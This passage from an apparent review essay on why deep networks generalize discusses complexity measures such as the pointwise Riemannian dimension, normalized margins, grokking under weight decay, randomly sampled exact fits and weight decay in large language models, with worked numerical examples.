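The marginal-likelihood bound passes these tests partly because it leaves out much of the training process. It approximates the architecture by a Gaussian process, the limit of an infinitely wide network with random weights. Its value is therefore the same for SGD and Adam, at any learning rate and for any length of training, so it can't account for differences that those choices cause. It also leaves out feature learning, and it applies to a function drawn at random from those that fit the data, which may differ from the function that training finds. Zhang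 and Louis acknowledge these limits and use the bound as a reference point. Louis also co-authored the 2020 paper that introduced the bound, so tests by other groups would be valuable.

### Counting the directions that features use

In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) measure the complexity of each trained network separately. They fix a probability distribution over networks before seeing the data and ask how likely a random draw is to produce nearly the same outputs as the trained network. If the probability is e^(−500), the pointwise dimension is 500. Allowing larger differences in the outputs lowers the dimension but increases the approximation error, and the generalization bound uses the best compromise between the two for each network.

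Estimating such a probability by sampling would take about e^500 draws, so Li and Xu derive an upper limit for fully connected networks. They add up, over the layers,

(input width + output width) × effective dimension of the incoming features.

The effective dimension is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary noticeably across the training inputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs whose features vary in only 10 directions, the product is 20,000, ignoring logarithms, while the layer has a million weights. The weight norms determine how much variation counts as noticeable, but when the features have low rank, the norms enter the bound only through a logarithm.

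Li and Xu computed this quantity, which they call the Riemannian dimension, for networks of increasing size.

| Network and dataset | Weights | Riemannian dimension | Generalization gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, width 64, MNIST | 6.0 million | 64 million | 2.1 points |
| Fully connected, width 4,096, MNIST | 115 million | 48 million | 2.1 points |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 0.27 million | 8.8 million | 7.5 points |
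| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 0.85 million | 5.2 million | 6.4 points |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 2.6 million | 5.8 points |

The dimension falls as the networks grow, apart from a rise between ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. For the fully connected networks, a norm-based bound from Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky is about five times as large at the greatest width as at the smallest. On CIFAR-10 the generalization gap falls along with the dimension. On MNIST the gap varies between 1.6 and 2.2 points with no clear trend, so the steady fall in dimension predicts little there.

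The values are also far too large to give a useful guarantee. The bound is of order √(dimension/n). For ResNet-110 with 50,000 training images, this is about 7, before constants. The dimension was larger than the number of weights in every network Li and Xu tested except the widest fully connected one.

The results for ResNets need particular caution, partly because the theorems cover only fully connected networks. Li and Xu report that the effective rank of the input layer fell from 384 in ResNet-20 to 0 in ResNet-56, but the input layer's features are the images themselves, which do not become simpler when the network gets deeper. The fall must therefore come from the other quantities in the calculation, the weight norms of the later layers and the chosen precision. ResNets normally contain normalization layers, so those weight norms may be as arbitrary as the ones that Zhang and Louis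 inflated.

Li and Xu's general theorem uses the features of the whole population as well as those of the training set. To compute the bound from the training set alone, they also assume that features which barely vary in one direction on the training inputs barely vary in that direction on new inputs. They describe verifying this condition as an open problem. Their experiments used SGD with momentum, so they don't test whether the measure stays stable when the optimizer changes.

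### Replies in defence of norms

A norm-based measure may fail because it uses the wrong norm. Zhang and Louis's linear theorem supports this explanation, since for a given p some norms level off and others do not. They recommend tracking a norm above the threshold to get a stable measure, but this is hard to do for a deep network because its effective p is unknown. The rescaling problem is easier to fix. When a trained network makes predictions, batch normalization, the most common kind of normalization in image recognition, multiplies each unit's signal by a fixed number and adds another. Absorbing these numbers into the weights and biases before computing a norm makes the result independent of the weights' original scale.

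Another reply is that a norm means little without the margin. Zhang and Louis divided the path norm by the margin, which lowered its typical variation only from a factor of 2.9 to 2.6. This weakens the reply for the path norm but does not settle it for other norms. Experiments that control the margin during training test it more directly.

It may also be right for a measure to change with the optimizer, because different optimizers select different functions. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should respond when the function changes, and object only to large swings when the predictions stay essentially the same. However, most of their comparisons match networks by test error, and two networks with the same test error can misclassify different images. Only the experiment with growing learning rates keeps the function fixed.

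Finally, the norm of the trained weights is only an upper bound on the function's representation cost. A ResNet-50 with a path norm of 100,000 might compute a function that weights with a much smaller norm could also express. A norm could then still explain why the network generalizes, but it would be the norm of those other weights, which none of these studies measured.

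## Experiments that change the norm

Comparing trained networks can't show whether a norm affects test error, because the training settings that change the norm also change other things. Some researchers have therefore set the norm directly, or let weight decay lower it after the network had fitted the training data. Others have skipped training and randomly sampled networks that fit the data exactly.

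### Setting the normalized margin in advance

In *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022) chose the normalized margin, the ratio of margin to norm, before training. They scaled all inputs to the same length and rescaled each layer to a fixed Frobenius norm after every training step. Their loss was the squared difference between the network's output and α times the label. At zero loss, the margin is α on every training example, and because the layer norms are fixed, α alone determines the normalized margin.

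Farhang and colleagues used this control to reverse an earlier result by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, who had found smaller normalized margins under random labels than under true ones. Farhang and colleagues found the same order on 1,000 MNIST images when they left the weights unconstrained. When they fixed the layer norms and set α to 100 for random labels and 1 for true ones, the random-label network had the larger margins, even after division by the spectral complexity from the original bound. Its test accuracy was 10%, compared with 81% for the true-label network.

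This doesn't contradict the original theorem. Any valid bound must be at least about 0.9 for a network that fits random labels and gets 90% of new images wrong. The bound increases as the normalized margin shrinks, so it must be even larger for the true-label network, which has a smaller normalized margin but an error of only 19%. At this scale the bound is too loose for its ranking of networks to be very informative.

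In another experiment, two networks had nearly identical normalized margins on the same 500 MNIST images, but one also had to fit 1,000 other images with random labels. That network reached 35% test accuracy, while the other reached 81%. Networks that fit the same images with the same margin and norm can therefore generalize well or badly. However, the chosen margin was small enough that a network could also memorize 1,000 random labels. That might not be possible at the largest margin the 500 images permit, so the experiment doesn't test the maximum-margin fit itself.

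Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks in a more ordinary way and varied the normalized margin in three ways: by changing the size of the starting weights, the target α with unconstrained weights, and the target α with fixed layer norms. Each time, test accuracy rose with the normalized margin and tracked it closely. When they plotted accuracy against the target margin divided by the product of Frobenius norms, the three curves nearly coincided.

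They explain this with a model of infinitely wide networks. They draw the weights at random with scale σ and keep only networks whose outputs on the training data equal γ times the labels. For a network with L layers, the output on a new input then follows a normal distribution with mean γm and standard deviation σᴸs. Because m and s depend on the data and the architecture but not on γ or σ, the ratio γ/σᴸ acts as the normalized margin.

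The formula for m gives the prediction of the minimum-norm exact fit for the wide network's kernel. Exact fits scatter less around this minimum-norm fit as their normalized margin grows. Suppose m = 0.5 and s = 1 for an input whose correct label is +1. A random exact fit then gives the right sign 69% of the time at a ratio of 1 and 98% of the time at a ratio of 4. Averaging the outputs of 16 networks with a ratio of 1 should also give 98%, because averaging divides the standard deviation by 4. Farhang and colleagues confirmed this kind of equivalence with ordinary networks that separated odd from even MNIST digits, where averages of many small-margin networks were as accurate as single large-margin networks.

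### Grokking as a slow drift towards small weights

Power and colleagues first described grokking, the late jump in test accuracy, in 2022. They trained a small transformer with weight decay on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. The network soon answered every sum in its training set correctly but began answering the others correctly only much later.

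Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, proved a theorem that could account for the delay. They study gradient flow on a training loss F with weight decay of strength λ:

dw/dt = −∇F(w) − λw.

When λ is tiny, the weights at first follow nearly the same path as they would without weight decay. If that path leads to an exact fit, the loss gradient vanishes there and only weight decay still acts. It pulls the weights towards zero, but the loss pushes them back whenever they leave the set of exact fits, so they drift along this set in the direction that lowers their l2 norm fastest. The drift takes a time of order 1/λ because the pull is proportional to λ.

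The earlier example with one training input, (1, 2), and label 5 shows both phases. Let training start at (100, −50) with λ = 0.001 and half the squared error as the loss. The equations then have an exact solution:

| Time | Output for (1, 2) | Squared norm | Output for the new input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12,500 | 100 |
| 1 | 4.97 | 12,480 | 100.9 |
| 1,000 | 5.00 | 1,697 | 37.8 |
| 3,219 | 5.00 | 25 | 5.0 |
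| 10,000 | 5.00 | 5 | 1.0 |

The network fits its training example by about time 1, but its output for the new input keeps changing for thousands of time units. If the true weights are (1, 2), the correct output is 1, and this later change removes almost all the error. If the true weights are (5, 0), the network's weights match them at time 3,219 but then move away, and the final output has an error of 4.

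Boursier and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem is only about optimization and does not by itself imply better performance on new data. For that, they rely on the observation that smaller norms often go with better generalization. The theorem also requires that the loss be smooth, which excludes ReLU networks, and that the path without weight decay stay bounded, which excludes classifiers that separate their training data perfectly. The drift leads towards KKT points of the norm on the set of exact fits, and these need not be global minima.

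Their experiments show the expected pattern. In one, they hid half the entries of a 20 by 20 matrix of rank 3 and trained a product of two matrices to reproduce the rest. Training loss fell quickly, but the learned matrix had many large singular values and predicted the hidden entries badly. From about time 100, all but three singular values shrank, and by about time 10,000 the learned matrix matched the true one. Weight decay on the two factors acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, so it favours low-rank matrices like the true one.

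They also trained a ReLU network with 100 hidden units on ten points from a function made of three ReLUs. The network fitted the points almost at once, with a jagged curve. It later drifted to a function with a much lower weight norm, fewer kinks and a much smaller test error, although the theorem doesn't cover ReLUs.

### Measuring the drift in modular arithmetic

*The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) directly tests whether training updates follow the predicted direction. It gives a proof similar to that of Boursier and colleagues, based on the angle of the loss gradient. Near an exact fit, the gradient becomes perpendicular to the set of exact fits, so it causes almost no movement along the set, and weight decay determines the direction. Musat trained small two-layer ReLU networks on modular addition and measured how closely each update aligned with the direction that reduces the norm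 fastest without leaving the set. The alignment was greatest while test performance was improving.

Musat also derived equations for the first layer alone by assuming that the second layer adapts instantly. Simulating training with these equations reproduced both the delay and the circular arrangement of numbers that earlier researchers had found inside networks that solve modular addition. Norm reduction can therefore accompany learning a useful representation, whereas in the two-weight example it only removes a leftover from the starting point.

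If weight decay causes the delay, its strength should determine how long the delay lasts. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, propose that the number of steps between fitting and generalizing is proportional to

ln(V₁/V₂)/(ηλ),

where η is the learning rate, V₁ is the squared norm when the network first fits its data and V₂ is the squared norm after it generalizes. The logarithm appears because weight decay removes a fixed fraction of the weights at each step. In their experiments V₁/V₂ ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. With ηλ = 0.001, shrinking by a fixed fraction alone would take between about 1,000 and 1,700 steps to close such a gap.

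Across 293 runs, the delay was nearly proportional to 1/λ (R² = 0.97), where λ is the weight decay, and to 1/η (R² = 0.92), where η is the learning rate. It also correlated with the logarithm of the norm ratio (r = 0.91). The learning rate result is weak evidence, since almost any gradual process takes twice as many steps when each step is half as large. The weight decay result is more specific and shows that weight decay controls the speed of the transition in these tasks. But changing λ doesn't separate the fall in the norm from other effects of weight decay, such as the new representation.

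Two further findings limit the law. Stochastic gradient descent never grokked at settings where AdamW reliably did. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the need for an optimizer that can fit the data despite strong weight decay. On sparse parity, where the label depends on a few input bits, the norm rose between fitting and the end of training, and all 15 runs generalized without a delay. They count this as a success for their theory, which predicts a delay only when the norm falls. Those networks therefore generalized without first moving to smaller weights.

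The theory treats the network as linear in its weights near an exact fit. Formally, this requires a width far above 2,000, but the transformers had a width of 128. Truong and colleagues reply that the norm decayed almost exactly exponentially in every run, as it would in a linear model. Their formula can also predict the delay as soon as the network fits the training data, with an average error of 35%.

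### Grokking without weight decay or with other penalties

Grokking can also occur without weight decay. Boursier and colleagues cite several examples in classification and report Lyu and colleagues' finding that the transition then tends to come much later and be less sharp. In these cases the weights usually keep growing, so a falling weight norm can't be the cause. A rising normalized margin could still be the cause, since Lyu and Li's theorem guarantees that the margin rises in networks without biases.

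For regression, Boursier and colleagues believe that grokking requires weight decay. The gradient of the squared loss is zero once the network fits the data exactly, so only weight decay can still move the weights. But a network whose training loss is small but nonzero can keep learning slowly without weight decay, so whether grokking requires it depends partly on what counts as fitting the data.

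*Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* reviews earlier work in which grokking also occurred with penalties on the l1 norm and the nuclear norm, so the l2 norm isn't essential. This supports a broader version of the theory, in which a weak penalty slowly selects among exact fits and helps generalization if it favours the right structure.

It is unclear how much grokking reveals about ordinary networks. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that it appears mainly on small algorithmic datasets and becomes less extreme with more data. Researchers have produced it on images and text, but they did so by greatly enlarging the starting weights. Attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed. When the starting weights are large, the first exact fit lies far from the one with the smallest norm. Most networks start with smaller weights, so weight decay may have much less to correct.

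### A small change of norm with a large effect

If a penalty helps only when it favours the right structure, the choice of norm should matter a great deal. *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* contains an extreme case. The setting is noiseless linear regression with far more parameters than examples, and the true weights are mostly zero. The norm depends on a number κ. To find the norm of a weight vector b, split it into two parts, b = u + v, in the way that makes

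‖u‖₁ + (c/κ)‖v‖∞

as small as possible. Here ‖v‖∞ is the size of the largest entry of v, and c = p/√(π ln(p/n)). The first term is cheap for vectors with few nonzero entries, and the second is cheap for vectors whose entries all have about the same size.

With 1,000 examples and a million parameters, c is about 215,000. Suppose 72 of the true weights are 1 or −1 and the rest are 0. Ignoring lower-order corrections, this is roughly the most nonzero weights that minimizing the l1 norm can recover from 1,000 examples. If we put the true weights entirely in u, their norm is 72.

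Another exact fit is dense. It gives all million weights nearly the same size, about 0.00034, and reproduces the labels through the choice of signs alone. Its norm is 0.00034 × 215,000/κ, or about 72/κ. This is 72.7 at κ = 0.99, which is larger than the norm of the true weights, and 71.3 at κ = 1.01, which is smaller. The dense fit's squared length is only 0.11, compared with 72 for the true weights, so its predictions for new inputs are close to zero.

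According to the theorem, as the numbers of examples and parameters grow, the error on new data relative to always predicting zero tends to 0 for every κ below 1 and to 1 for every κ above 1. The relative training error tends to 0 in both cases. The setup deliberately fixes the number of nonzero weights at a critical value and uses labels without noise, so a jump this sharp should be rare in practice.

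The paper also examines when moving from a close fit to an exact one improves prediction. For penalties on an l_r norm with r between 1 and 2, and with few examples per parameter, it does if the true weights are sparse enough, and the improvement is larger for smaller r. With an l2 penalty, moving to an exact fit never helps to first order, and with noisy labels it makes predictions worse. In transformers trained on modular arithmetic, the gains late in training were larger when the network's outputs were scaled down. The paper treats this as qualitative support, since the norm that such a transformer favours is unknown.

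### Drawing exact fits at random

All these experiments use gradient training, which is itself biased toward certain solutions. Guess and check avoids this bias by drawing random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly.

In 2023 Chiang, Ni and colleagues reported in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* that, when training sets were small, networks found in this way had test accuracy comparable to those trained by stochastic gradient descent. They used LeNet, a small image-recognition network, with more than 10,000 parameters and 2 to 32 training images from two classes. Fitting the training images did not guarantee good test accuracy, since the same architecture could also fit them and get 10,000 test images wrong. They proposed the volume hypothesis, that exact fits that generalize well fill much more of the space of weights than exact fits that don't.

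Weight norms can hardly explain this result. The sampler drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, so with 10,000 weights the squared norm is about 3,333 and typically varies by only about 1% between draws. Guess and check can therefore barely select for small weights, though it may still favour functions that small weights could express.

However, Chiang and colleagues compared gradient descent with random fits at similar training losses, measured after normalizing the weights of each layer. They note that gradient descent would do much better without this matching, because most random fits have higher losses. For a classifier that already fits its data, a lower normalized loss means larger normalized margins. In their experiments, networks with lower normalized losses had better test accuracy whichever method produced them, which agrees with the results of Farhang and colleagues in ordinary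 training.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced part of the similarity to the starting weights. Weights between −1 and 1 produce such large outputs that the loss is already tiny when the network first fits its data. Gradient descent then almost stops, leaving small margins. They trained 2,000 LeNets on 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7:

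| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Gradient descent, starting weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Gradient descent, standard starting weights | 96.3% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, so random exact fits achieve about 70% of the improvement over guessing that well-tuned training does. The architecture seems to account for much of the generalization in this small task, and gradient descent for the rest. Greater width helped gradient descent, which found larger margins, but left random fits mostly unchanged. Greater depth made both worse.

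Farhang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the margin from that of the method used to find the network. They randomly sampled networks that fit five MNIST images exactly, then used gradient descent to train a matching network for each, with the same layer norms and the same outputs on those images. At some widths, the average test accuracy of the sampled and trained networks still differed noticeably. Gradient descent and random sampling can therefore favour different functions even at equal norm and margin.

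All these experiments use tiny training sets because the number of sampling attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of training examples. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of matching each label, fitting 16 images would take about 65,000 attempts on average, and fitting 32 would take more than four billion.

### Why random exact fits can generalize

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) explain in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* how uniformly drawn weights can favour simple functions. They assume that a narrow teacher network produces the labels and that each weight takes one of Q values, including zero. A wide network computes the same function as the teacher if some of its units have the teacher's weights and the remaining units have outgoing weights of zero. The incoming weights of the remaining units can then take any of the Q values, so many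 weight settings compute the teacher's function. Far fewer settings compute a function that needs all the units.

Let P be the probability that a random draw computes the teacher's function. Guess and check needs at most about 1/P draws before it finds an exact fit, so it effectively chooses from a list of 1/P functions drawn before it saw the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is below ε if the number of examples exceeds

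(ln(1/P) + 3 ln(2/δ))/ε.

For two-layer networks without biases, with d inputs, k units in the teacher, h units in the wide network and Q possible values per weight, ln(1/P) is at most (dk + h) ln Q. With d = 784, k = 10, h = 1,000 and Q = 256, this bound is about 49,000. Guaranteeing an error below 10% then takes about 490,000 examples, compared with more than 43 million if every weight of the wide network is counted. Even the smaller number is far more than the 60,000 training images in MNIST.

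In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extend the argument to deep networks with continuous weights. A random network then has zero probability of copying the teacher exactly, so they show instead that each weight can change slightly without changing the function much. If a network of width w and depth d explains the data, random networks of width W and depth D that fit the data exactly have an error of at most order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms. This bound depends only logarithmically on the limit on the size of the weights, whereas norm bounds for deep networks multiply the norms of all the layers.

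The theorem also allows for wrong labels. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong and the network has width W, the error bound can be as small as order Wε when the depth grows suitably with the sample size. But with a width of 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, Wε is 10, so the bound is uninformative unless wrong labels are very rare.

Random exact fits don't always generalize. Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, use a product of weight matrices to recover a low-rank matrix from a few measurements. They prove that random exact fits get worse as the product gets wider, until they are no better than a random draw that ignores the data. For linear networks, this happens because a product of very wide random matrices behaves like a matrix with independent entries, so its measured parts give no information about the rest. Gradient descent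 from small starting weights does well on such problems.

Alexander and colleagues prove that, with suitable scaling, randomly drawn linear networks that fit the training data exactly approach perfect generalization as depth grows. A product of many random matrices of fixed width is close to rank one, so the random draws tend to have low rank. Peleg and Hein, however, found that greater depth worsened generalization in randomly drawn image classifiers that fit their training data, which suggests that an architecture's bias helps only when it matches the task.

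The result on width is compatible with that of Buzaglo and colleagues. Their bound grows with the width h, so it becomes useless if the network widens while the number of examples stays fixed.

Both the architecture and a norm penalty can act as soft preferences, which make some solutions more likely without ruling any out. Classical theory usually limits the functions that a model can express. With a soft preference, the model can be arbitrarily flexible. It can fit random labels but still learns a simpler function when one fits the data. This accounts for the random-label experiments without requiring the l2 norm to be the relevant measure of simplicity. But this explanation predicts little until someone specifies the preference and shows that it suits real data.

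### Weight decay in large language models

Unlike the networks in these experiments, large language models often see most of their training text only once and never reach zero loss. An exact fit may be impossible. *How much do language models memorize?* measured a capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a billion parameters can store 3.6 billion bits. A trillion tokens (word fragments) would contain about 280 times as much information even at one bit per token.

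There is also little generalization gap to explain with a norm. If each batch of text is new, the loss on it before the update is an unbiased estimate of the current model's population risk, so training loss and test loss fall together. The two-phase theorem doesn't apply either, because there is no set of exact fits.

Weight decay can improve a model by changing how training proceeds. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* (2024), D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues argued that when training makes nearly a single pass over the data, weight decay lowers the training loss and makes training more stable, rather than acting as a conventional penalty on complexity. One mechanism is that weight decay acts like a higher learning rate in networks with normalization layers.

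The norm explanation applies more directly when a language model trains repeatedly on a small dataset, as in some fine-tuning, because the model can memorize its examples. Even then, the weights may shrink too slowly to matter. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, weight decay alone takes about 100,000 steps to shrink the weights to 37% of their original size, and a short fine-tuning run ends long before that.
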